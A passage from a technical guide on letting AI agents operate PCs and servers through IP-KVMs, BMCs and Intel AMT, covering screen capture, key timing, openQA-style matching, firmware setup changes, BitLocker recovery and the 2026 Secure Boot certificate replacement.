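| BMC through Redfish or IPMI | Power state, sensors, event log, sometimes the boot stage; text if the target has a serial console | Power commands, next boot device, text to the serial console; disk image on many | No picture, keyboard or mouse |
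| BMC's remote console | Pictures of the server's screen | Keys, pointer | Made for a person with a browser |
| Intel AMT | Pictures, including firmware screens; text console | Keys, pointer, power, one-time boot device | Only on vPro PCs, and only after setup |
| Hypervisor console | Virtual screen from power-on | Keys, pointer; the host handles power, disks and snapshots | Only for virtual machines |

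An agent can check whether the operating system is running through a BMC's Redfish interface, without a screenshot that a model could misread. Redfish can't report the text of an installer's error message, so an agent that works on servers does best with access to the BMC's remote console as well. Pulsed Media's *McxBMCView* provides this access for one common make of BMC. It opens the remote console in a headless browser, saves the server's screen as an image and types into the console. Pulsed Media intends it for scripts and AI agents.

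AMT needs no extra equipment, but it does need setup. The screen-and-keyboard feature works only on vPro-branded systems, according to Intel's *Creating a KVM connection*, and cheaper versions of AMT lack it. In AMT 11, according to Intel's setup guide, the feature stays off until an administrator activates it remotely, even if someone has turned it on at the PC. An administrator should do this before anything goes wrong. AMT can also show a consent prompt on the target's screen, which would stall an unattended job. kvm-pilot can turn the prompt off, but this requires a separate permission because it would let someone watch a user's screen without asking.

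Software that lists support for all of these may not have been tested on the actual hardware. DustinTrap discloses that three of kvm-pilot's six drivers, those for Redfish, PiKVM and BliKVM, have run only against emulators. The live tests covered the GL-RM1PE, an older Dell server through IPMI, and the Latitude through AMT.

### What the model gets to work with

An MCP server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and description. kvm-pilot has 34, including tools that take a screenshot, press a key, mount an image, cut the power, and classify the start-up stage shown in a screenshot. Some control devices have an MCP server built in. Liang explains that on Sipeed's NanoKVM-Go, the user turns on MCP in the settings and copies an address and a key into the agent's program. The agent then connects only to the NanoKVM, not directly to the target. Liang's example for the OpenCode agent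 also turns off the check of the device's security certificate, which is acceptable only on a trusted network.

*AgentKVM*, by iamtwz, offers the same basic functions without MCP, as commands such as `agentkvm screenshot` and `agentkvm type` that any agent with a command line can run. The project is at an early stage, and its commands may still change. With either approach, it's worth reading the list of functions before buying hardware, because an agent can't press the power button if the interface has no function for it.

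### Products and prices

A ready-made IP-KVM cost between about $40 and $400 in 2026. Root.cz's *JetKVM Mini* lists the Ethernet model at $39 and the Wi-Fi model at $42, with orders shipping from mid-November. Shipping to the Czech Republic adds about $20.

Mendoza (2026), in *NanoKVM-Go compact USB-C KVM supports WiFi 6 and 4K capture*, lists Kickstarter prices of $49 to $69 for the NanoKVM-Go, which carries video, input and its own power over a single USB-C cable. The Go+ costs $79 to $99 and adds a searchable screen history, which might help an agent find a message that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots, if the history records often enough. Linux Journal's *NanoKVM-Go Brings AI-Powered Hardware Control to Linux with a Compact USB-C KVM* warns that specifications and delivery dates may change, as with any crowdfunded product.

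TinyPilot began as instructions for building an IP-KVM for under $100, and the company now sells finished devices such as the Voyager 2. In *I tested every IP KVM in my Homelab*, Geerling recommends PiKVM's models and objects only to their price, roughly $270 to $400. *A Capable KVM Built With The ESP32* (Skyforest, 2026) describes ESPKVM, which people can build themselves, as a very complete package. ESPKVM's creator advises against using it over the public internet because nobody has reviewed its security yet.

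For an agent, power control, a documented interface and quick recovery after display changes are worth paying for, while a high resolution and frame rate are of little use.

### A bench check before relying on it

It is best to test the whole chain on a target in the same room, with nothing important on it, before using it from a distance. Liang suggests starting with actions that are easy to confirm, such as reading the screen. DustinTrap recommends keeping the agent in read-only mode until the hardware has proved reliable, and that mode is enough for reading the screen.

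1. Restart the target and take a screenshot every second through the agent's own interface, not the browser. Check that the maker's logo, the setup menu and the boot loader all appear, and note how long the picture disappears between them.
2. In the setup menu, press the down arrow once and check that the highlight moves by exactly one entry. In the operating system, type a line with y, z and all the common punctuation marks into a text editor and compare it with the original.
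3. Move the pointer to the centre of the screen and near each corner, and click something harmless. Repeat this in the setup menu if it supports a mouse.
4. Shut the target down with a short press of the power button, start it again, and then force it off with a long press. Check each time that the power state shown to the agent matches the machine on the bench.
5. Mount a small bootable image, find its name in the one-time boot menu and start from it. Then eject it, restart, and confirm that the target starts from its own disk.
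6. Unplug the control device from the network and find out what still works. kvm-pilot counts several routes through the same device as a single route, because they all fail together. A login over SSH is a separate route while the operating system runs, and a BMC or AMT is one even when it doesn't. If the control device itself hangs, somebody has to cut its power, so put it on a remotely switched socket or make sure that a person nearby knows which plug to pull.

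## Reading the screen and timing the keys

Programs were operating boot menus and installers by screen and keyboard well before AI models could read a screenshot. openQA, a free test tool used by the openSUSE Linux project, installs an operating system by comparing the screen with stored images at each step and sending the keys that lead to the next step. It normally runs in virtual machines, but at least two teams have also used it on physical computers, with the same kind of video capture and emulated USB input that a hardware-level agent uses. An agent will face most of the timing problems those teams had.

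### Matching stored images

openQA's name for a stored image is a needle. As openQA bites' *What are Needles* (2021) explains, a needle consists of a full screenshot and a small file that lists the rectangles to compare and how closely each must match. The example needle, for the image editor GIMP, requires a 90% match on the title bar and 85% on a logo, and openQA ignores the rest of the screen. Several needles can share a tag, so one test script can work on versions of a system that look slightly different.

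openQA's test scripts are short. One in its starter guide waits up to 15 seconds for the boot loader, presses Enter, and waits up to 300 seconds for the desktop. The first limit is shorter than the usual 30 seconds because the boot loader menu disappears by itself. If the expected screen doesn't appear in time, the test fails. openQA therefore rarely acts on a screen it hasn't recognised, but it can't get past a dialog that nobody has captured beforehand.

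In 2022 the Qubes OS project, which develops a security-focused operating system, described running openQA on laptops. Each laptop had a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which captured the HDMI output and acted as a USB keyboard and pointer. openQA works on images of 1024×768 pixels and shrinks anything larger. Shrinking a 1920×1080 picture made some text unreadable and distorted the rest so much that the project couldn't reuse reference images from its other tests. The project solved this by making the laptops output 1024×768. Some vision models also shrink large screenshots, so setting the target machine to a low resolution may help an agent too.

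The firmware company 3mdeb later built a similar system around a PiKVM and a desktop motherboard. Its *Hardware setup for testing Qubes OS via openQA* includes the log of a half-hour run in October 2023. When the GRUB menu matched its needle, the script pressed the up arrow, then E to edit the boot entry, then the down arrow three times and End. It typed about 50 characters of extra boot options and pressed F10 to start, all in about two seconds. A script can type that fast only because its author knows what each key will do. 3mdeb rewrites the board's firmware before every run, so the settings are always the same and the installer always starts.

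### Where matching breaks

Many failures come from changes in appearance. A new font or logo can invalidate many needles at once. openSUSE (2021) advises its testers to leave version numbers out of needles, because they change with every update, and not to match a whole table row, because the columns resize to fit their contents. A vision model handles such changes far better, and an openSUSE developer proposal, *openQA tests needles elaboration using AI image recognition*, suggests replacing needles for this reason. In openQA's initial support for AI models, described in SUSE's *openQA introduces native MCP Support*, a model can read test results and logs but can't operate a machine.

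A better model doesn't remove the timing failures. The screen can match the expected image before the system is ready for input, and the next key press then seems to have no effect. openSUSE recommends checking both the text and that the "Next" button is no longer greyed out. A change on the screen doesn't prove success either, since it may only be a button's animation, as a comment on one of openSUSE's test tickets points out.

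Waiting until the screen stops changing can take too long or end too early. In openSUSE's *Reduce waiting timeout in yast2_hostnames while cursor is blinking*, a check for one second without change ran to its 30-second limit every time because the text cursor kept blinking. In openSUSE's *'alt-s' did not stop countdown in install_and_reboot, again*, the check reported a still screen while a reboot countdown was running, probably because it had compared two images from within the same second.

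os-autoinst's *lib/utils.pm*, which documents helper functions for openSUSE's tests, has a special case for a winter version of the GRUB menu with moving penguins. That screen never becomes still, so the script just sleeps for three seconds. It also types very slowly at the boot loader's prompt, which can lose keys. Fixed pauses like these look crude, but Fedora's instructions for code reviewers warn against suggesting their removal without understanding why they are there.

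### The loop with a model in it

A model replaces the needles, and the rest of the procedure stays much the same. The loop that BliKVM recommends, in which the model looks, acts and looks again, needs some extra checks before anyone leaves it alone with a machine. In pseudocode:

```
failures = 0
loop:
    frame = capture()
    if there is no picture, or it is older than the last key sent:
        check power and video signal, wait 1 s
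        if this has lasted 60 s: stop, report "no usable picture"
        continue

    phase = classify(power, video signal, serial text, frame)
    if phase == goal: stop, report "done"
    if time in phase > limit[phase]: stop, report "stuck in", phase

    action, expected = model(task, phase, frame, history)
    if action == wait: wait 5 s, continue

    if the relevant part of capture() differs from frame: continue
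    send(action)

    capture until expected appears, for at most 10 s
    if expected appeared: failures = 0
    else:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures == 3: stop, report the last frame
```

The numbers are starting points, and the 60 seconds in particular are too short for a server that takes minutes over its self-test.

With each action, the model has to state the result it expects, such as "the highlight is on the Boot tab". Otherwise the program would have to count any change on the screen as success, including an animation or a clock update. The model takes several seconds to choose an action, and a menu may time out in the meantime, so the program takes another picture just before sending the action. It should compare only the part of the screen that the action depends on with the earlier picture, or a blinking cursor will keep making it start over.

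When the expected result doesn't appear, the program sends the model a new picture of the screen instead of repeating the key. If the first key press was only slow to take effect, a second down arrow selects the wrong entry, and a second Enter may accept a dialog that the model hasn't seen. Repeating is sometimes safe. For example, the os-autoinst helpers click a button up to three times if the screen hasn't changed within two seconds.

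The loop sends one action at a time for the same reason. Supported Systems' *Give an Agent a Hypervisor*, the script of a 2026 talk about a tool for operating virtual machines, describes what happened without this rule. A fixed series of keys was meant to open a menu, move up to the games and press Enter, but the highlight didn't start where the speaker assumed, so the keys selected Shutdown. The next screenshot showed a dialog that offered to reboot, with Enter as the default.

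If the model checks the screen after every action, at 4 seconds per turn, the eight actions in 3mdeb's two-second log would take 32 seconds. That's usually acceptable, because most menus wait once opened. Where it isn't, the model can send several keys together if the result doesn't depend on the starting position, such as Home followed by two down arrows in menus where Home jumps to the top. It should still check the screen before any key that confirms a choice, since even a small chance of error per step adds up over a long installation.

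### Naming the boot phase

A program can wait for the right moment only if it can tell which stage of the start-up the target has reached. The `classify_screen` tool in DustinTrap's kvm-pilot assigns a screenshot to a phase such as `bios_menu`, `grub_menu`, `installer_progress`, `login_prompt` or `crash_screen`. The tool can use Claude or a model running on the user's own computer, in which case no screenshots leave the network.

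Calling a vision model for every frame is the most expensive way to find the phase, and often an unnecessary one. DustinTrap intends kvm-pilot to take the answer from the cheapest signal available and to use a vision model only when nothing cheaper will do. Roughly in order of cost, the signals are:

| Signal | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power state or power light | Whether the machine is on | What it is doing |
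| Video signal and resolution | Whether there is a picture, and whether the display mode has changed | Which program is drawing it |
| Boot progress from a server's BMC | The stage, for example that the operating system is running | The text of an error message |
| Text from a serial console | Boot messages, a login prompt, many crashes | Anything the machine shows only on the screen |
| Comparison with the previous frame | Whether something changed | What changed, and whether it matters |
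| Text recognition | Known words, such as "login:" | Often which entry has the highlight |
| Vision model | Phase, layout, highlight | Whether the model read the screen correctly |

The control device determines which of these an agent can use. Serial text is worth using where it's available, even if the picture is good. openQA's guide recommends it for tests with many commands, since it is much faster than typing and reading screens, and a font change can't break it. The guide also warns that at that speed a script can send input before the previous command has finished, so the script should wait for the prompt before each command.

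kvm-pilot's `wait_for_state` repeats the classification until the phase that the agent asked for appears. A single call can last up to 300 seconds, and the agent chains calls for anything longer. If the time runs out, the tool returns `reached=false` with the last phase it saw, and doesn't raise an error. An agent that ignores this value will carry on as though the wait had succeeded. Supported Systems found a mistake of this kind in its own code. The function for deleting a virtual machine told it to quit, waited ten seconds, and deleted its disk without checking that it had stopped.

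DustinTrap's documentation gives no error rates for the classifier, so it's hard to judge how much to rely on a phase name. The classifier seems likely to confuse some screens, such as the black Windows crash screen and an update screen. The names are also coarse. For example, `bios_menu` covers both a one-time boot menu and the page that erases the Secure Boot keys, so the model still has to read the screen before acting.

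A key press can also arrive too late. One of DustinTrap's examples waits up to two minutes for the GRUB menu and then presses Enter. If the menu is on the screen for five seconds and each check takes four, GRUB may start the default entry before the key arrives. This matters only if the agent wanted a different entry.

### Reading firmware menus as text

Older firmware menus and many boot loaders use text mode, a grid of characters in a fixed font, usually 80 columns by 25 rows. Text recognition works best on these screens. Amir (2026), in *BIOS-to-Text in Action*, describes how the USBridge-KVM 2.0 reads the captured video with a recognition model on its own chip, with no internet connection, and shows the firmware menu as text in an SSH session. The device sends keys typed into that session to the target through the emulated keyboard.

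The text takes about 10 kilobits per second, compared with the 5 to 20 megabits Amir gives for ordinary IP-KVM video, so it works over a poor mobile or satellite connection. A person or program can also copy a serial number or network address from it. According to Mendoza, the device can run scripts that wait for a particular string before sending keys, and agents can get the recognised text through MCP. In *Feeding text mode BIOS into Claude AI via SSH*, a demonstration with the same device, Claude identified the menu structure from the text and suggested settings. All of this comes from the maker, which gives no count of misread characters.

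Firmware menus often mark the selected entry only by its colour, so a plain text copy of the screen may list every entry without showing which one Enter would choose. If the copy lacks colour, the agent should check a screenshot before confirming anything.

The larger gap is graphical UEFI menus, which the device can't yet read. General text recognition can still pick out words on such a screen. NixOS, another Linux distribution, has used the open-source program Tesseract to read its test machines' screens for more than five years, according to a post in NixOS Discourse's *LLM/VLM for NixOS VM test screenshot analysis*. But testers rarely use text recognition in openQA, even though its needles support it. Words alone also don't show which tab is open or whether a switch is on, so a vision model is the practical choice for a graphical setup menu.

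### When the key window is shorter than a model turn

In an illustrative case, a PC accepts F2 for 2 seconds after its logo appears, and a model turn takes 4 seconds from the screenshot to the key press reaching the target.

Suppose a screenshot catches the logo the instant it appears. The model's F2 press arrives at second 4, 2 seconds after the firmware stopped accepting the key. Even with that perfectly timed screenshot, a model twice as fast would only just reach the end of the window. Reading the screen more accurately doesn't help, so the agent's key press can't depend on seeing the logo.

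The agent can press the key on a timer, with a small program that taps F2 every half second from the moment the power comes on. About four taps then land inside the 2-second window, wherever it falls. At one tap per second, about two do, which leaves a spare if the target misses one. At one tap every three seconds, all of them could fall outside the window. Separate taps are better than holding the key down, because a held key may reach the firmware as a single press that came too early.

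openQA has a function for this, `send_key_until_needlematch`, which repeats a key until the expected screen appears. By default it makes 20 attempts with one second for each, so it covers about 20 seconds. That is enough for most desktop PCs, but a server needs a higher count.

The taps also have to stop in time. If the model has to notice the setup menu itself, at least eight more taps will go into the menu during its 4-second turn. F2 may have a function there, such as switching between a simple and an advanced view, which would leave the model on a screen it doesn't expect. It's better for the program to compare each frame with a stored picture of the menu, again an openQA needle, and stop tapping when they match. This works well because the comparison takes a fraction of a second and the menu on a particular PC rarely changes.

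The other way is to choose the next boot target beforehand, so that the agent doesn't have to press a key at the right moment. From a running operating system, the agent can request firmware setup for the next restart or set the BootNext variable. On servers and on PCs with AMT, kvm-pilot can set a one-time boot device through the management hardware. On one laptop, the boot loader loaded over the network couldn't read the local disk, so the Qubes OS project started a small Linux system over the network and set BootNext from there. These methods need either a system that still starts or management hardware. On a PC with a broken disk and no BMC or AMT, the agent can only time its keypresses.

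GRUB's countdown is easier to deal with. Pressing an arrow key normally stops it, and the menu then stays until somebody chooses an entry. A program can watch for the menu and press the key, so the model has no time limit for choosing. The model should check which entry is highlighted before it chooses, since the arrow key has probably moved the highlight.

If repeated taps never open the menu, the cause may be the keyboard rather than the timing. In VirtualHere's *KVM/IP Emulator Dongle*, a user reported an emulated keyboard that worked in the operating system but not in the firmware, and suspected missing support for the boot protocol. More restarts would not fix such a problem, so after two or three failed restarts with the timer running, an agent should report the keyboard as a possible cause.

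### Black and outdated pictures

A captured picture can be black because the machine is off, the screen itself is black, the display mode has changed, or video capture has stopped working. 3mdeb's capture tended to stop whenever the target restarted or changed mode. openQA checked the video timing every 3 seconds and restarted the capture if the timing had changed. This wasn't enough, so 3mdeb also made the capture restart every 4 seconds regardless.

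The agent should check the signals that are easy to read before it changes the target's power state. If the power light is on and there is a video signal, the fault is probably in the capture. If there is power but no signal, the target may be between display modes, and waiting does no harm. kvm-pilot can also collect the control device's events for up to 30 seconds, including changes in power and video, which may reveal a mode change that happened between two screenshots.

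Inferring the power state from the video is risky, because a program that mistakes a running machine for a stopped one may press the power button and shut it down. 3mdeb used the video because it had no better method, and in the published log the check returned "unknown" because another program was still using the capture device. 3mdeb recommends reading the power light instead.

An outdated picture does more harm than a black one because it looks normal. The agent presses a key, gets the old screen back, concludes that the key had no effect and presses it again. In an extreme case, 3mdeb tried a common streaming protocol and the pictures arrived 10 to 30 seconds late. An agent should request single snapshots instead of taking frames from a stream made for viewers, and check when the device captured each one. If no capture time is available, the Caps Lock light can show whether the target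 still responds. 3mdeb also found that the first frame or two after a mode change may be partly green, and the program should discard them.

### Progress bars that stop

Installers and updates can show the same percentage for many minutes while working normally. A spinner may keep turning after the work has failed, and a program that looks for any change on the screen would count that as progress. The agent should record the percentage or the name of the current step and measure how long it has stayed the same.

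If the control device monitors the disk light, the light gives some evidence independent of the screen. When a progress bar is stuck at 38% but the disk is busy, the process is probably still running. When the disk is idle, the process may be waiting for a download, or for an answer in a dialog hidden behind the main window.

It helps to set two time limits on a wait. The os-autoinst helpers include a function with a soft and a hard timeout, and its example records a problem after 60 seconds but keeps waiting until 300. An agent could look more closely and tell the operator at the soft limit, then stop at the hard limit. It should not force a restart just because either limit has passed, since interrupting a disk or firmware write can do more harm than a long wait.

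### Finding out where the keys will go

A screenshot doesn't always show which field or button will receive the next key. A text cursor blinks, so about half of all screenshots miss it, and some installers mark the selected button with only a thin outline. Taking two or three screenshots at uneven intervals usually captures the cursor. If it doesn't, the agent can press Tab once and see what changes, or type a letter and delete it. Typing a letter is safe in an ordinary text field, but it may trigger a shortcut in a menu, where an arrow key is the better test.

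The mouse pointer can be just as hard to find. KolibriOS, the small operating system in Supported Systems' talk, ignored absolute pointer input, so the model had to find the pointer by pushing it into a corner, as HIDAgent does. The model needed fifteen rounds of trial and error to work this out. After the developer built the method into the tool, going from a cold start to a running game took two calls. The same approach can work for a firmware menu that an agent will visit often. Once the agent has found a reliable way to the boot page, someone can save the keys as a script that checks the screen at each stop, and leave the model to deal with the screens that don't match.

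## Changing firmware settings and choosing what to boot

A firmware setup menu can hold a few hundred settings, and a typical job changes one of them. The main risk is changing something else along the way, because a wrong storage or boot setting can stop the PC from starting. An agent should therefore work in a fixed order:

1. Record the current state. If the operating system still runs, note the firmware version, whether Secure Boot is on and whether BitLocker protects the disk. In setup, open every page and save a screenshot, scrolling long lists to the end.
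2. Enter setup, either by tapping the key on a timer or by asking the running system to restart into it.
3. Find the option and read its help text, which most menus show beside the list.
4. Change that option and nothing else.
5. Save and exit, reading the confirmation box before accepting it.
6. Restart, and check the new value from a source other than the setup screen.

Recording every page may take several minutes, but after an accidental reset the screenshots might be the only record of how the PC was set up. Some firmware can save its settings as a profile or to a USB stick, which is better than relying on screenshots.

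### Turning on virtualisation support, key by key

Many virtual machine programs run slowly or not at all unless the processor's virtualisation support is on, and some PCs ship with it off. In this example, a Windows 11 PC has an Intel processor and a setup menu with the tabs Main, Advanced, Boot and Exit. The agent has prepared for a disk-encryption prompt (see below), opened setup, and sees the Main tab.

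| Key | What the next screenshot should show |
|---|---|
| Right arrow | The Advanced tab |
| Down arrow | Highlight on "CPU Configuration" |
| Enter | Processor settings, including "Intel Virtualization Technology [Disabled]" |
| Down arrow, one press at a time | Highlight on that line, with help text about virtual machines |
| Enter | A small box with "Disabled" and "Enabled", highlight on "Disabled" |
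| Down arrow | Highlight on "Enabled" |
| Enter | The box has gone and the line ends in "[Enabled]" |
| F10 | A question whether to save and exit, highlight on "Yes" |
| Enter | A black screen, then the maker's logo |

On some PCs, the final confirmation box lists the changes. It should list exactly one here. If it lists more, the agent should answer "No", exit without saving and start again.

After signing in to Windows, the agent can open PowerShell and run `(Get-CimInstance Win32_Processor).VirtualizationFirmwareEnabled`, which should print True. However, Windows 11 often starts its own hypervisor once virtualisation support is on, and this command then prints False, so the agent should also run `(Get-CimInstance Win32_ComputerSystem).HypervisorPresent`. On a physical PC, True from either command is enough. If both print False, it's worth shutting the PC down fully and starting it again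 before going back to setup, since some PCs apply this setting only after a complete power-off.

### Wrong turns in setup

The most likely mistake is to pick an option with a similar name. On many Intel PCs, "VT-d" is next to the virtualisation setting, but it controls virtual machines' direct access to devices. AMD boards call the main setting "SVM Mode", so an agent that searches for the word "virtualization" may not find it.

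Boot settings are easy to confuse. The Boot Manager page on Lenovo's edge server lists "Boot Option Maintenance", "Set Boot Priority", "Boot From File" and "Select Next One-Time Boot Option" within a few lines of each other. To start once from a USB image, the agent should choose "Select Next One-Time Boot Option". "Set Boot Priority" would change the boot order permanently, and "Boot Option Maintenance" can also delete entries.

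"Load defaults" is often on F9, next to F10 for saving, and it resets every setting in the menu. This may change the storage mode the PC uses to access its disk and make Windows crash as it starts. The reset does no harm until it is saved, so the agent should exit and discard the changes. If it has already saved, it has to restore the earlier settings from its screenshots.

Leaving without saving is harder to notice. An agent that backs out of the menus with Escape eventually reaches a prompt such as "Quit without saving?", usually with "Yes" highlighted, and pressing Enter again discards the change. The PC then starts normally, so the agent can only discover the mistake through the check in Windows.

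If a USB stick doesn't appear in the list, an agent might also switch the boot mode from UEFI to the older BIOS style, often labelled "Legacy" or "CSM". That can hide the installed Windows, which expects UEFI, and it changes what the TPM records. A better first step is to check whether the control device is presenting the image.

If a firmware option is greyed out, it may depend on another setting or on a firmware password, so the agent should ask somebody instead of experimenting.

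### Other routes to the same result

The setup screen is only one way to choose what a machine starts, and usually the least reliable.

| Route | What it needs | How long the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Setup screens | Picture, keyboard, the right key at the right time | Until somebody changes it, unless the menu has a one-time option |
| One-time boot menu | The same | One start |
| Restart into setup, requested by the running system | A working operating system and an administrator account | One start, and the agent still has to use the menus |
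| BootNext variable, set by the running system | The same | One start |
| BMC, through Redfish or IPMI | A server and a BMC login | One start or permanently, depending on the request |
| Intel AMT | A vPro PC with AMT set up | One start |

A running system can request the firmware setup menu by setting a variable called OsIndications. scottph (2020) added this request to FreeBSD's boot tool, *efibootmgr*, and a reviewer confirmed that it applies only to the next boot, so the PC doesn't keep returning to the menu.

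With Redfish, a program sends the BMC a boot target, such as `Cd` or `BiosSetup`, and either `Once` or `Continuous`. `Continuous` is best avoided because the server then returns to the same target at every start. IPMI has an equivalent request, but by default it expires if the server doesn't restart within about a minute.

Many BMCs also expose firmware settings as named values, so a program can turn on virtualisation support on a server without opening a menu. DustinTrap's kvm-pilot can set boot devices but not firmware settings, and its documentation refers users who need to change those to more complete libraries such as sushy. Dell, HP and Lenovo offer ways to change firmware settings on their business PCs from inside Windows.

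When one of these interfaces exists and works, an agent should therefore use the screen only as a last resort. Setting a value by name avoids selecting the wrong line in a menu, and a program can read the value back. The screen is still necessary on a consumer PC with no working operating system and no management hardware, and for settings that the maker left out of its tools. Even with a structured request, it makes sense to watch the first start on the screen, since a BMC can accept a request that the firmware then ignores.

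### Boot loader menus

After the firmware has chosen a disk, the boot loader may offer a second choice. GRUB lists installed systems and kernel versions, and picking one with the arrow keys and Enter normally affects only that boot.

GRUB can also edit an entry for one start. Suppose a Linux PC shows a black screen after a graphics driver update. The agent highlights the usual entry and presses E to open it as text. It moves to the end of the line that begins with `linux`, types a space and `nomodeset`, and presses Ctrl+X or F10 to start. Pressing Escape instead discards the edit. Long lines wrap on the screen, so the end of the line may be one or two rows further down. Text added to the next command by mistake will have a different effect or none.

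Once Linux is running, `cat /proc/cmdline` prints the options it started with, so the agent can check them independently. If the option helped, the agent can make it permanent from the running system. Otherwise, a restart brings back the old entry.

A one-time boot choice is safer than a stored one because a bad one-time choice can normally be undone with one restart, while a bad stored choice comes back at every start, possibly on a machine that nobody can reach any other way. The worst case is probably a boot order with USB first and an installation image still attached. If the image installs without asking questions, the PC will wipe and reinstall itself each time it restarts. kvm-pilot classes changes to the boot configuration as destructive operations, along with cutting the power, which seems right.

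If the device chosen for a one-time boot doesn't start, the firmware goes on to the normal boot order, according to ManualsOnline's *Extensible Firmware Interface Specification*, a copy of Intel's older standard. An agent that expected an installer may then be typing into the installed system. On Linux, `efibootmgr` shows which entry the PC started from, as BootCurrent. The Linux command `grub-reboot` chooses a GRUB entry for the next start only, and GRUB has to erase that choice afterwards. On some disk layouts, such as LVM or RAID, GRUB can't write to the disk, so the PC keeps starting from that entry.

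Windows has the same pair of options. `bcdedit /bootsequence` sets the next start, and `bcdedit /default` sets all later ones.

### Why a firmware change can lock the disk

The TPM records the boot in numbered registers, and the registers BitLocker uses determine which firmware changes bring up the recovery prompt. According to Microsoft's list of BitLocker policies, BitLocker uses registers 7 and 11 by default on PCs that support this. Register 7 records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys the firmware trusts, and BitLocker uses register 11 for its own access control. On other PCs, BitLocker uses register 11 along with registers 0, 2 and 4, which cover the exact firmware code, add-in code and boot manager.

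| Change | Registers 7 and 11 | Registers 0, 2, 4 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning Secure Boot on or off, or changing its keys | Recovery prompt | Probably none |
| Updating the firmware | Usually none | Recovery prompt |
| Turning on virtualisation support | Probably none | Probably none |
| Clearing or turning off the TPM | Recovery prompt | Recovery prompt |

The "probably" entries are inferences from what each register records. Firmware settings such as virtualisation support should be recorded in register 1, which neither default includes, but firmware doesn't always follow the standard. An administrator can check which case applies by running `manage-bde.exe -protectors -get C:`, which reports "Uses Secure Boot for integrity validation" in the first case.

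Microsoft's pages disagree about whether changing the boot order triggers a BitLocker recovery prompt. The list of common BitLocker questions warns that it will, but *BitLocker recovery overview* limits this to devices with TPM 1.2, the older version of the chip. Windows 11 officially requires TPM 2.0, so the risk there is probably small, but the advice to keep the hard disk first still makes sense. If USB or disc drives come first, removable media found at startup, including an image on a control device, can look like a changed boot order.

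#### What to prepare

Before any firmware change, somebody should find the recovery key and check that it belongs to this PC. Owners don't always know they have one, because some PCs turn on encryption automatically and save the key to the Microsoft account of whoever set the PC up. On company machines, the key is usually in one of Microsoft's directory services, Entra ID or Active Directory. These can hold several keys for one computer, and the recovery screen shows an identifier for picking the right one.

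The other precaution is to suspend BitLocker, which leaves the disk encrypted but stores a key for it on the disk, unprotected. The TPM record then doesn't matter. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery* gives the sequence for turning Secure Boot back on in a Surface, Microsoft's own brand of PC:

1. In PowerShell as an administrator, run `Suspend-BitLocker -MountPoint "C:" -RebootCount 0`.
2. Restart into setup and change the Secure Boot option.
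3. Restart, sign in to Windows and run `Resume-BitLocker -MountPoint "C:"`.

If `Suspend-BitLocker` is run without a `-RebootCount` value, Microsoft says protection comes back after one restart, but a firmware update may restart the PC several times. With a value of zero, BitLocker stays suspended until somebody resumes it, so the agent must not report success before `Get-BitLockerVolume C:` shows `ProtectionStatus` as On. When BitLocker resumes, it ties the key to the new record of startup measurements, and the changed setting no longer causes recovery key prompts.

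#### If the prompt appears anyway

If the agent has just changed a setting, it should first restore the old value, which will often clear the prompt even if nobody can find the key. Microsoft says an owner who has no key and can't reverse the change has to reset the device and lose the files on it.

Once the agent has the recovery key, it must type 48 digits. Microsoft recommends using the function keys, F1 to F9 for the digits 1 to 9 and F10 for 0, because the number keys on some keyboards don't work before startup. Function keys also avoid the layout problem with an emulated keyboard. The digits come in eight groups of six, and each group is a multiple of 11, so a program can catch most copying errors before it types anything.

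The digits of the recovery password appear on the screen, so they also appear in the agent's screenshots. Microsoft's *BitLocker operations guide* recommends replacing a recovery password after use, and there is even more reason to do so if the screenshots went to a model in the cloud.

### Replacing the 2011 Secure Boot certificates

In 2026 nearly every organisation with Windows PCs had the same firmware job to do. Microsoft lists a replacement for each of the expired certificates:

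| Expired certificate | Date | What it signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Updates to the lists of accepted and refused software | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders and add-in card software | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

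After a missed date, a PC can still start and be updated. A Microsoft employee called the dates hard deadlines but said the update procedure stays the same afterward.

Most PCs don't need anyone to open a firmware menu to get the new Secure Boot certificates. Microsoft says many PCs made since 2024 came with them, and Windows can install them on others. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* (2025) describes a scheduled task that runs every 12 hours on targeted PCs. The task adds the new certificates to the firmware's list of accepted signers, then adds the new KEK, then switches to a Windows boot manager signed with the 2023 certificate. The last step needs a restart. Each step has to succeed before the next begins.

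A rough order for a fleet is to install the PC makers' firmware updates first, because Microsoft says the certificate updates depend on them to apply correctly, then test the certificate updates on at least four machines of each combination of maker, model and firmware version, and then extend them in stages. A company with 300 PCs in twelve such combinations would start with 48. Windows logs event 1808 when the new certificates are in the firmware and 1801 when they aren't. Management software can collect these events from every PC overnight, so reading them from screenshots would waste time.

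Quite a few PCs dropped out of this process, and a hardware-level agent is useful for them. HP's BIOS updates of April 2026 caused BitLocker recovery loops and boot failures on some business laptops and workstations when they tried to apply the certificates, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026), and HP has since published corrected firmware. Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* describes a similar fault in an update that arrived through Windows Update. According to a single commenter on a forum event page by Microsoft's Heather Poulsen, some Dell machines may also need a manual step in setup before the firmware uses the new certificates. The commenter says BitLocker recovery can follow, as one would expect from a change to register 7. Suspending BitLocker first should prevent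 that.

Some PCs can't take the update. On these, the built-in Windows Security app shows that the update is paused because of a known fault, or blocked because of the hardware or firmware. It would be a mistake for an agent to turn off Secure Boot in response, because Microsoft says this leaves the PC less secure than keeping the old certificates.

A PC that has switched to the new boot loader will also get errors at startup if it returns to the old certificates, according to Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*. Many setup menus have an entry such as "Restore factory keys", and on a PC whose firmware predates 2023 the factory keys are the old ones. "Load defaults" could also restore the old keys on some models. An agent working on an updated PC should use neither option unless it knows which certificates the firmware will restore.

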